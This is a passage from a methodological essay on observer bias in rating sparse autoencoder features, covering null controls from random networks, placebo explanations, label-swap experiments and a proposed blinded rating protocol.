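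A shared expectation can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the old SAE's features are as good as the new one's, and each SAE has 50 features that should pass, 20 obvious failures and 30 borderline cases. Each researcher passes 27 of the new SAE's borderline features but three of the old one's, so the new SAE scores 77% and the old one 53%. Across all 200 features, the researchers agree 94% of the time and have a kappa of 0.87. A standard significance test on either researcher's ratings gives p < 0.001. If three researchers with this bias took a majority vote, the false gap would grow from 24 points to about 28, because the vote would overturn most of the borderline verdicts that went against their expectation.

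Blinding these researchers might make them agree less. Suppose each researcher can't see the SAE's name and passes a random half of the borderline features. Their agreement falls to 85% and kappa to about 0.67, but both SAEs score about 65% and the false gap between them disappears. A lower kappa after blinding is therefore not evidence that the ratings got worse.

It can be hard to tell whether a method of reducing noise has uncovered a real difference or introduced a bias. Oikarinen and colleagues found that ratings were noisy for concepts that appear in few images. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a worker who is wrong 23% of the time will correctly select 77 of those and wrongly select 2,277 others. The team therefore showed workers more of the informative images and combined the workers' answers with estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text.

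On the ViT model, SigLIP's estimates widened the gap between the top two methods. With them, Linear Explanations scored 0.245 and its closest competitor 0.157 (p = 0.004). When the team used the same statistical method without the estimates, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093 (p = 0.43). Perhaps SigLIP removed noise that had hidden a real advantage. But the winning version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to write its explanations, according to an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), so the evaluation may have favoured explanations that reflected SigLIP's own mistakes. The team obtained similar results with SigLIP 2, but that model could share some of its predecessor's errors. Linear Explanations had the highest average score even without SigLIP's estimates, so they affected the size of its lead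 but not its first place.

### What a single rater cannot show

Bricken and colleagues relied on one annotator to rate their features and neurons, and Ye and colleagues also used a single annotator. A study like this can't estimate how much its results depend on who did the rating. Its confidence intervals can account for variation between samples of features, but not between annotators.

Repeating items can show whether a single rater is consistent. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a study that gave annotators five questions twice and compared their answers, and separately checked whether different annotators agreed. The same could be done with feature dashboards by slipping a few repeats into the list. But repeats won't reveal that a rater is applying the same unusual standard every time.

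A rater's strictness matters less in a comparison between two methods if it applies equally to every feature. A preference for one method's features still affects the result. In the blinded comparison of three ways to visualize a feature, the first rater's judgments alone would have shown EnergyDPS and MACO to be nearly equal, while the third rater's alone would have shown an overwhelming win for EnergyDPS.

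## Which errors remain when the rater is blinded?

Blinding removes only the errors that come from knowing a feature's origin. A blinded rater can still find a theme in unrelated snippets, and even a careful one can misjudge a feature because of what the dashboard leaves out. Researchers need other controls to detect these errors.

### Themes in noise

Null controls measure how often a rater finds a theme that isn't there. For instance, researchers could show the rater random snippets with random words highlighted. If the rater calls 20 out of 100 such items interpretable, the false-positive rate is about 20%.

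That rate affects how to read the main result. Let p be the share of a study's features that the rater passes, f the share of null controls that the rater passes, and s the share of truly interpretable items that the rater passes. The share of features that are truly interpretable is then

t = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose p is 70% and s is 95%. If f is 5%, then t is 72%, but if f is 40%, t is only 55%. To estimate s, researchers need positive controls, which are items that clearly have the property. The formula also assumes that uninterpretable features fool the rater as often as the null controls do. Null controls made of random snippets are probably easier to reject than a real feature that mixes three topics, so the estimate of f may be too low.

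### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A feature from a network with random weights is a more realistic null control. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of their model's weight matrices, so any difference from the trained model had to come from how training had arranged the weights. Some of the features they could not interpret were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code. A more generous rater might have labelled these "LaTeX" or "code". Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

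Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used an automated judge for a much larger comparison. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with two versions in which they replaced trained weights with random numbers. A noise control kept the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so its input contained no information about the text.

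The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, based on texts that activated the feature. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other texts activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The random and trained networks had similar scores, while the noise control was close to chance. The overall scores appear in graphs, but Heap and colleagues also list scores for randomly chosen features from the largest model, two from each of eight layers. Those features have the following averages:

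| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The last column measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and it is close to 0 for a single-token feature. None of the 16 features from the untrained network had a spread above 0.16. In the trained network, the average spread rose from 0.09 in the first three layers to 0.47 in the other five.

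One objection is that single-token features are the easiest for a language model to explain, so a random network can score well without containing anything interesting. Heap and colleagues' later analysis supports this. In the random networks, scores fell as features became active on more tokens, while the trained network also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well.

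A wrong explanation can still score highly. One feature from a randomised network activated on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama's explanation was "polite expressions of gratitude", yet it scored 0.946. The judge presumably used some clue other than the explanation's meaning.

Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusions when they revised their paper. The first version suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revision, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the problem to the scores. It says that getting similar scores for trained and random transformers does not mean that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained ones. It also says that the features from trained transformers are more complex and abstract than those from random ones,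 especially in later layers.

### Why random networks can have meaningful features

Random networks can produce clear features because they do not erase the structure of their input. Suppose the vector x entering a layer is a combination of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are nonzero, so an SAE may still be able to separate them. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with toy data, and leave open whether random networks only preserve such structure or also add to it.

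A random network is a suitable null control for only some questions. One feature in a randomised Pythia model was active on the word "vegetables". A rater who says this feature has a clear meaning is right, and would be wrong only to infer that the network had learned something about vegetables. To test whether raters see themes that do not exist, researchers need something closer to the noise control.

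Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted parts of the SAE to random values. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE, and another copy of GPT-4o-mini used the descriptions to predict which texts activated each feature. The predictions averaged 88% accuracy for this restricted SAE and 90% for a fully trained one, compared with 50% for guessing.

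The directions in the restricted SAE were only partly random, however. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. (Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.) The encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature and therefore appear on its dashboard, was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of features had an accuracy above 70%. That version is the more relevant null control for someone reading a dashboard.

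Korznikov and colleagues also looked briefly at the best-scoring features and found apparently abstract themes in the restricted SAEs, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Because they picked top-scoring features and knew which SAE each one came from, this shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

### Why the random-network studies do not test blinding

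Bricken and colleagues knew that their network was random and found little meaning in its features beyond single tokens. Heap and colleagues' automated judge worked from explanations and gave features of random networks high scores. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether knowing the network's origin explains the different results. Bricken and colleagues relied on researchers' impressions of a tiny one-layer model, while Heap and colleagues used a language model's predictions about much larger networks. Bricken and colleagues also set single-token features aside, whereas Heap and colleagues counted them as successes. Both studies found many single-token features in random networks, so their results may hardly conflict.

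Knowing which network each feature came from could still have influenced Bricken and colleagues. They had reason to hope that the random network's features would look meaningless, because this would support their claim that the trained model's features reflected learning. Researchers could test for this influence by showing two groups of raters the same mix of features from a random and a trained network, and telling only one group where each feature came from.

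### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general statistical argument for comparing against random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

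The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some measures of the network's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. As in the salmon study, the results were deliberately not corrected for the number of tests.

Blinding the rater does not correct for a researcher's search through thousands of features for a good example. If one meaningless feature in a thousand looks convincing, a search through 4,096 meaningless features will turn up about four, and a blinded rater who sees only those four may approve them all. Choosing features at random avoids this. A researcher who does search should run the same search on a null control and see how good its best examples look.

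Correcting for the number of tests does not help when a result is well above chance but no better than a random network's. Suppose a blind rater passes 80% of a trained network's features, 10% of null controls made from random snippets, and 60% of the features from a random network with the same architecture. The trained network's pass rate is far above that of the null controls, but training accounts for only 20 percentage points of it. With 50 features from each network, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 38 points. *Dead Salmons* recommends this kind of comparison and suggests others for narrower questions, such as using a partially trained network or randomising only one block of it.

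A null control cannot show which of several explanations is right. The paper calls this problem non-identifiability and describes it as more fundamental than errors due to chance. In the earlier example of feature 2,041, the labels "apologies" and "customer complaints" fitted the top examples about equally well, and both would easily pass a control that uses random snippets. To choose between them, a researcher needs texts that fit only one of the labels, such as an apology between friends or a complaint that nobody apologises for.

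### Correct answers without understanding

A task with a right answer prevents generous ratings, but people may be able to solve it without understanding the feature. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) examined a common task for image models. Participants see some images that strongly activate a unit of the network and others that activate it least. They then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Someone guessing should be right 50% of the time.

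As a control, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 out of 50,000), which should reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 model (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%). Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. If one of the new images resembles the weakly activating examples, the other is probably the answer.

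An earlier study found ResNet-50 more interpretable than ViT-B/32, with an accuracy of 83% against 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, the ranking reversed, with ViT-B/32 scoring 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scoring 23 above its own.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. If participants always answer correctly on units they understand and score at the baseline on the rest, the share of units they understand is (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline), which is between 56% and 59% for both models. The control is therefore a good reason to doubt ResNet-50's original lead, but a much weaker reason to think ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. Other tasks with a right answer need a similar check. In the intruder task, for example, researchers could test whether the random highlighting reveals the answer.

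### Confidence

Bricken and colleagues' rubric gave up to 3 of its 14 points for the rater's confidence in an interpretation. Colin and colleagues' main study suggests that confidence can be misleading. It used SAE features from six image models and responses from 377 people recruited online. Some participants clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature was active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

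Participants were most confident about features from the model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68. Yet DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on how closely people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. ViT-B/16 had nearly the same confidence rating, 3.61, and came first on both.

Across the six models, confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with the plausibility of the descriptions and 0.30 with agreement between participants. Colin and colleagues measured plausibility by using a separate model to compare the descriptions with the images. With only six models, these correlations are very imprecise, and a rough 95% interval for the first runs from −0.65 to 0.90. They also compare model averages, so they do not show whether a person's confidence is a useful guide to individual features. The DINOv2 result is still a good reason to test an interpretation on new examples, as the clicking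 task does, instead of asking raters how sure they are.

### Seeing only the strongest activations

Suppose a feature activates strongly on 500 apologies and weakly on 9,500 texts unrelated to apologies. A dashboard of the 20 strongest examples might show only apologies, and any sensible rater, blinded or not, would label the feature "apologies". A random sample of 20 activating texts would contain only about one apology.

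The choice of texts can cause a related error. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The texts that most strongly activated a neuron could suggest a single clear concept in one collection and a different concept in another. *Dead Salmons* cites their work as an early case of explanations that look valid without reflecting what the network computes.

These errors can be detected by sampling examples from the whole range of activation, or by repeating the inspection with a different collection of texts. When Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range, they found that even SAE features fitted their interpretations less well at lower activations, possibly because an SAE can learn a direction slightly different from the one that best matches the concept. The blinded comparisons of gated SAEs and transcoders relied mainly on the strongest examples,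 so their raters could easily have missed such inconsistencies.

### Texts that a feature misses

Even a dashboard that covers the whole range of activation shows only texts that activate the feature. A rater may see 20 requests for harmful information and reasonably label the feature "harmful requests", without learning that it stays inactive on many other harmful requests. One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because the algebra feature already covers it.

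*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for this by giving a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asking it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In one large SAE, 1,347 of the features tested had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) were at 0.2 or less. These percentages may not apply to the whole SAE, because the study excluded nearly four-fifths of the 10,000 features it sampled, leaving out those that were rarely active and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

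A low score could also mean that the language model wrote texts that did not really resemble the examples. To check this, the study asked people to compare 102 texts with examples that activated a feature, without telling them where each text came from. Sixty-two were new texts that did not activate the feature, 24 were positive controls that did, and 16 were null controls that the language model had written for unrelated features.

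The raters called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, almost the same as the 83% for the positive controls. They rated all 16 null controls "weakly related" or "unrelated", so they were not approving everything. With so few null controls, their true rate of mistaking unrelated texts for related ones could be as high as about 20%, but that is far too low to explain the 79%.

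## How much could unblinded inspection inflate interpretability findings?

No published study appears to have asked people to rate the same features or circuits both with and without knowing where they came from. The blinded rating studies had no unblinded group for comparison, and other papers used only unblinded judges. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors worked together to inspect 30 random features from each of their SAEs. They expected errors in both directions, because they might see a single meaning in a polysemantic feature or miss an abstract one.

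Experiments on other kinds of judgement give some idea of how large the inflation could be.

### Swapping the labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran an experiment that could serve as a template for interpretability. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people which passage in a pair better matched a given style. Each person saw the pairs with no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

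| Labels | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in all three conditions, so the 13.7-percentage-point difference between correct and swapped labels is good evidence that the labels changed people's choices (odds ratio 1.75, 1.46 to 2.11). An ordinary unblinded study uses correct labels, so the 7.5-point gap between the first two rows is the better guide to what blinding would change. That gap was enough to turn a small lead for GPT-4 into a small deficit.

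The intervals are probably a little too narrow. Each person made five choices, but the width of the intervals suggests that Haverals and Martin treated all 2,780 choices as independent. Some of the effect could also be due to prestige, because the labels named Queneau, a celebrated author. The team tried more neutral labels only on language models.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separated the effect of a label from a real difference in quality. Its 500 participants rated advice written by people or by a language model, and some of the advice was labelled with the wrong author. The model's advice scored 0.59 points higher than the human advice regardless of the label, while advice labelled as human scored 0.31 points higher than advice labelled as AI, regardless of who wrote it. If the two effects add, a study with only truthful labels would have found a lead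 of about 0.28 points for the model, less than half its actual lead. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that people preferred texts labelled "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong.

Most of these participants presumably had nothing to gain from either answer, so a label can sway people who have no stake in the result. But "human" and "AI" have strong associations for most people, while "Gated" and "JumpReLU" have them mainly for someone who has spent a year working on one of them.

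False labels can also change the thing that people are judging. Born describes a 1960s experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and colleagues gave students rats to train. Some students believed their rats came from a "bright" strain and others a "dull" one, though all the rats came from the same colony. Every group with supposedly bright rats got better performance from them. The students may have handled those rats more patiently, in which case the rats really did learn faster. Inspecting a feature in a trained network doesn't change the feature, so feature inspection doesn't have this source of inflation.

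### Explanations that carry no information

People may also approve of an explanation simply because there is one. Researchers can test for this with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information. Medical researchers routinely use placebo controls, but *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that such controls are not the norm in evaluations of new computer interfaces.

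Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used an AI assistant to teach chess tactics. After a recommended move, some participants read "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have inferred from the recommendation, while others read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They concluded that most explanations, whatever their quality, make users more satisfied.

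Their next experiment only partly supported this. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim a US Social Security pension. During practice, a third received useful explanations, a third placebos and a third none. Everyone then took a test without help.

| Explanations during practice | Average error on the test, in years |
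|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People given useful explanations did significantly better than those given placebos, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations, which surprised the team. People rated the useful explanations as somewhat more helpful than the placebos, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). In this experiment, the placebos didn't clearly raise ratings, but the ratings were a poor way to tell placebos from useful explanations.

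Placebo explanations have had mixed effects in studies of image models, where an explanation is often a map of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), neither real maps nor random ones significantly changed people's accuracy or their trust in the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with 1,150 participants in which an uninformative map made people worse at predicting what a classifier would do.

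People can also be very willing to approve what they see. With one kind of map, participants in *HIVE* (2021) believed 72.4% of a bird classifier's correct predictions and 67.2% of its incorrect ones. Some of that willingness may not come from the maps, since people might also accept predictions shown without them.

A fluent but vague label already on a feature dashboard, such as "contextual emphasis", could have a similar effect on a rater. Hiding the feature's origin would not help, because the rater would be reacting to the label. The placebo experiments are therefore evidence that pass rates can be too high in general, not that raters favour one method over another.

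### When blinded readers check published claims

The closest analogue in AI research is a blinded study of figures from computer-vision papers. Such papers often show the outputs of several methods side by side and state which is best on some criterion, such as preserving thin structures. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned these claims into multiple-choice questions, mainly to test AI judges. The study also asked two people to answer 126 questions from 87 papers. Both knew computer vision, and neither had helped to build the answer key. Each question showed two to four outputs in shuffled order, without method names, captions or the paper's claim. The claimed winner was always the paper's own method or a variant of it.

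Both raters chose an output on 88 questions. One rater picked the authors' winner on 62.5% of them and the other on 68.2%, compared with 32.7% expected by chance. The raters chose the same output on 62 questions (kappa 0.59). Their shared choice was the authors' winner on 47 of those and a competing output on the other 15.

The gap has several possible causes besides observer bias, so it doesn't show that the original judgments were right about two-thirds of the time and that bias explains the rest.

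Ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of the raters' disagreement with the authors. The two raters, neither of whom had a method to promote, agreed with each other on only 70.5% of the questions. They agreed with the authors on 65.3% on average, about five points less. An unbiased third person might not have agreed with the raters much more often than the authors did. The raters also differed in how readily they made a choice, with one answering "cannot tell" on a single question and the other on 30% of them.

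Missing context probably explains some of the gap too. The raters answered 79 questions a second time after seeing a reference image, such as the photograph the methods had processed. Their agreement with the authors rose from 58.2% to 64.6% and from 43.0% to 55.7%, though Vu and colleagues point out that seeing the same outputs twice may have contributed to the increase. The raters also had to judge whether some images matched a text prompt without seeing the prompt.

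Badly formed questions can also widen the gap. The team excluded 24 further questions after an audit for problems such as a reference image appearing among the options. The raters had agreed with the authors on only 29% and 4% of these questions.

Selecting figures can have the opposite effect and hide inflation from a study like this one. If a paper prints only images on which its method wins, blinded readers will agree with the authors.

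The 15 questions on which both raters contradicted the authors are the most likely cases of overclaiming. They make up 24% of the questions on which the raters agreed (95% interval roughly 15% to 36%). Even these may not be overclaims, because both raters lacked the same context and could have made the same mistake. To isolate observer bias, Vu and colleagues would have needed a second group of readers who saw the same outputs with the method names visible.

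### What the medical estimates would imply

We can also roughly estimate the inflation by assuming that feature raters are as biased as the average unblinded assessor in a clinical trial. The paired trials gave an ROR of 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes, and Pitre and colleagues later obtained 0.86 from a larger pool of mostly cancer trials.

To apply these figures, count a feature as a failure if the rater calls it uninterpretable. Suppose two SAEs are equally good, and that raters pass a share p of the old SAE's features. If all the bias favours the new SAE, the share of its features that they pass is

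q = p ÷ (p + ROR × (1 − p))

With p at 50% and an ROR of 0.64, q is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.32), or about 61%. The false advantage depends on the baseline:

| Old SAE's pass rate | New SAE's, with ROR 0.64 | New SAE's, with ROR 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 23% |
| 50% | 61% | 54% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% |

The confidence intervals for the RORs make the middle row less certain. The first interval, 0.43 to 0.96, corresponds to a range of 70% to 51%, and the second, 0.81 to 0.92, to a range of 55% to 52%. Pitre and colleagues treated an ROR of 0.90 as the smallest bias that would matter in medicine, which here would raise 50% to 53%.

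A bias of this size would matter most when researchers compare similar methods. Dunefsky and colleagues rated features blind and found 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. If the true count were 38 for both methods, unblinded rating that favored transcoders with an ROR of 0.64 would raise their count to about 42, a slightly larger lead than the study found. An ROR of 0.86 would add only one feature. Both biases are far too small to explain the gap between neurons and features in Bricken and colleagues' ratings.

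The calculation covers only the gap between methods. Suppose a blinded rater would pass 50% of each SAE's features, while an unblinded rater would pass 61% of the old SAE's and 71% of the new SAE's. The ROR is still 0.64, but a paper that reported only the new SAE's pass rate would overstate it by 21 percentage points.

### Should the medical estimates carry over?

There is good reason to expect at least as much bias in feature inspection as in clinical assessment. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, the review of ant experiments, lists four conditions that make observers more prone to bias: the variable is poorly defined, the thing observed is hard to perceive, the assessment is subjective, and the observer has an interest in the result. A researcher judging whether 20 snippets from their own SAE share a clear meaning arguably meets all four, while many of the clinical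 assessors met only some.

AI researchers have also noticed this bias in themselves. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) compared human explanations with maps of the words that mattered to a language model. Before the study, its authors checked some of the maps and judged a map good when it highlighted the words they would have picked. But a map can match a reader's intuition without being faithful to the model, just as a feature's top examples can match a hoped-for label.

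The medical estimates, however, may not carry over even from one branch of medicine to another. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* notes that paired comparisons in general medicine found overestimates of 27% to 36%, but questions whether these apply to oncology. Two earlier studies of tumour response, covering 22 and 23 trials in which doctors knew the treatment, found no evidence of overestimation. If bias can differ that much between cancer doctors and other doctors, there is little reason to expect the bias of people who read feature dashboards to match the average for either group. Page and colleagues also report moderate inconsistency between the trials behind the 0.64 estimate (I² of 45%, meaning that nearly half of the variation was beyond what chance would explain).

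Some raters may be too strict with their own features. The two authors who rated attention features said they set a relatively high bar. A researcher who expects sceptical reviewers might fail every borderline feature, particularly if the paper's main claim rests on something else. Some of the gap between blinded and unblinded assessments in medicine may also come from blinded assessors having poorer information, as when they worked from photographs. That problem would not arise if two people rated the same dashboard and only one saw the method's name.

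The arguments for applying the 61% figure to interpretability are stronger for a researcher rating their own new method than for a hired rater who has never heard of it. The figure is a reasonable guess at what could happen when researchers rate their own methods, and the true figure could well be higher. It is probably too high for hired raters.

### A direct test

A fairly simple experiment could replace this guesswork. Researchers would draw 250 features at random, half from a new SAE and half from a standard one, and have three different people rate each feature. One would see no label, one would see a label naming the SAE it came from, and one would see a label naming the other SAE. A program would randomly assign raters to these conditions. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) has already used unlabeled, truly labeled and falsely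 labeled material with language models as judges.

The result is 750 ratings, of which 250 carry the label "new method", 250 carry the label "standard method" and 250 carry none. The same features appear in all three groups, so their real quality cancels out. The main quantity to estimate is

label effect = share passed when labelled "new" − share passed when labelled "standard"

The unlabelled ratings show whether one label raises the verdicts or the other lowers them. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, both happened.

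Researchers may also want to know how much an ordinary unblinded study would exaggerate the new SAE's advantage. For that, they would use only the true labels and subtract the blinded gap:

inflation = (new − standard, with true labels) − (new − standard, with no labels)

Dividing the corresponding odds ratios instead of subtracting the shares would give an ROR that readers could compare with the medical ones.

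The required number of ratings depends on how large the effect is. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If raters pass 75% of features under one label and 85% under the other, n is 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 250. Smaller effects need many more ratings:

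| Shares passed | Equivalent ROR | Independent ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | 0.53 | 250 |
| 75% and 82% | 0.64 | 475 |
| 75% and 78% | 0.86 | 3,800 |

An experiment with 250 ratings per group could therefore miss a bias of the size found in medicine. If it found no difference, the 95% interval would still include effects of seven or eight points in either direction. Estimating the inflation takes more data than estimating the label effect because it involves four shares. If true labels raised the new SAE's share from 75% to 85% and left the standard SAE's at 75%, researchers would need about 540 ratings per share to detect the inflation.

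These numbers apply only if the ratings are independent, which they will not be if a few people supply them all. If each person rates ten features under a single labelling condition, and differences in strictness between people account for 10% of the variation, the experiment would need nearly twice as many ratings. Showing every person a mixture of labels avoids most of that increase, because each person's strictness then affects both groups equally. But a person who sees both labels may guess the purpose of the experiment and try to compensate. Haverals and Martin kept each participant in one condition for this reason, and never mentioned AI to those who saw no labels.

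Judges who see no labels may still work out where a feature came from. In the poetry experiment that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses, 230 people who had no information about authorship rated each of ten poems and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. Recording the rating first stops the guess from altering it, but participants then expect the question for the next poem, which could affect their later ratings. The consent page had also said that the study was about authorship. In a test with features, it would be safer to ask for all the guesses after all the ratings.

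Adding some items with known answers would show whether the labels make raters less accurate or only change their ratings. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, using computer-generated pictures of abstract animals. They controlled attributes such as colour and shape, measured how much each one affected an image classifier, and checked 240 participants' answers against those measurements. Two sophisticated explanation methods did no better overall than a plain grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output. In a study where raters judge features, the known items could include null controls and features that researchers had built into a small model.

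The hardest part is finding the right raters. Crowdworkers would be easy to recruit, but they have no reason to prefer one SAE to another, so a null result from them would be weak evidence about researchers who rate their own work. SAE developers would be better raters, if they rate features from newly trained SAEs that they have never inspected. The experimenters should ask them beforehand which method they expect to win and by how much, then check whether those with stronger expectations show a larger label effect. Because false labels deceive the raters, the experimenters would also need to explain the deception afterwards.

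## How can feature inspection be blinded in practice?

A team can blind its raters without first measuring how biased they would be without blinding. Suppose the team has trained an SAE and wants to know whether the SAE's features are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. Two people will rate a mix of 100 features, 100 neurons and 50 null controls. A coordinator from outside the project will hold the key that links each item to its source. Born suggests a similar arrangement for animal experiments, in which a trusted colleague keeps the table showing which mouse received which drug. The key should not be kept in a shared folder, where the raters could open it. Monaghan and colleagues cite documented cases of clinical researchers who deliberately broke the blind by comparing pills or reading restricted notes.

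### Planning the comparison

The team starts by writing down the question, the rubric and the analysis. Under the rubric, raters could write a one-sentence description of the feature and count how many of the 20 texts on the dashboard fit the description, with 16 as the pass mark. Asking only "Is this feature interpretable?" leaves too much to the rater. The raters try the rubric on 20 practice items that will not be in the study and discuss their disagreements. The team does not change the rubric after this discussion.

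The plan also needs a rule for excluding items. The two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* left out features that did not activate at least once in 100,000 inputs, so the reported percentages cover only the remaining features. The rule is sensible, but a team that chose its threshold after seeing the ratings could exclude many of its failures.

A program then draws the features and neurons at random. With 100 items in each group, the team has more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 70%. It would probably miss a difference between 50% and 60%, which takes nearly 400 items per group to detect reliably.

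Exploratory work can't be blinded, because researchers don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Born advises keeping exploration separate from hypothesis testing and blinding the final analysis of the hypothesis. For example, a researcher can browse 300 dashboards with every label visible, form the impression that the new SAE has clearer features, and write a rubric that captures the impression. The blinded study then uses features that the researcher has never opened. If the finding concerns a single feature, there are no unseen features to hold back for the study, but a rater who has not seen that feature can still judge it among similar ones.

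The team must also decide whether to match the groups on firing rate, the share of tokens on which an item is active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compared 25 features from each of three SAE designs, sampled so that each design had the same mix of rare and common features. Without matching, one design could score better only because its features fired less often and so had fewer chances to misfire.

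Matching is harder to justify when comparing features with neurons. If SAE features are clear partly because they are rarely active, matching removes some of the advantage the team wants to measure. There may also be few neurons to match, since many are slightly active on almost every token. The team could use the random samples for its main result and report a matched subset separately.

To make the null controls, the program copies the dashboards of 25 other features and 25 other neurons. It keeps the number and strength of the highlights but replaces the texts with random snippets and highlights random words. The program also shows 25 of the 250 items twice (ten features, ten neurons and five null controls) to check whether each rater is consistent, so each rater will see 275 dashboards.

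### Preparing the dashboards and collecting the ratings

A standardized dashboard hides where each item came from, much as surgeons sometimes cover every possible incision site with the same large dressing so that staff cannot tell which operation took place. The dashboard gives each item a random code and shows 20 snippets of equal length, four from each of five levels of activation. It scales the highlighting to the item's own maximum activation and leaves out the firing rate, the layer and any existing label.

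A program should choose the snippets, because a person who knows their source can bias the rater through the selection. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a blinded committee that rules on a medical event from a summary by an unblinded researcher. The researcher may have exaggerated or understated the event, and the committee can't correct for that. A blind rater would be in the same position if the SAE's developer had picked the "representative" examples.

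The order of the dashboards also matters, because raters get tired and their standards drift. The 275 dashboards divide into 11 sets of 25, each with ten features, ten neurons and five null controls in random order. Repeated items appear at least a few sets after the originals. Each rater gets a different order and does not know what a set contains.

The raters work separately. In the study of attention layers, two authors gave joint verdicts, so readers can't tell how often they would have disagreed. Each rater saves a verdict before opening the next dashboard and cannot go back to it. The coordinator stores the completed ratings and gives the analyst the items sorted into groups 1, 2 and 3, without saying which is which. If raters reject nearly all the null controls, the analyst will easily recognise that group, so the analyst should write the analysis code beforehand and test it on made-up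 ratings. The coordinator reveals the key only after the analyst finishes the planned analysis.

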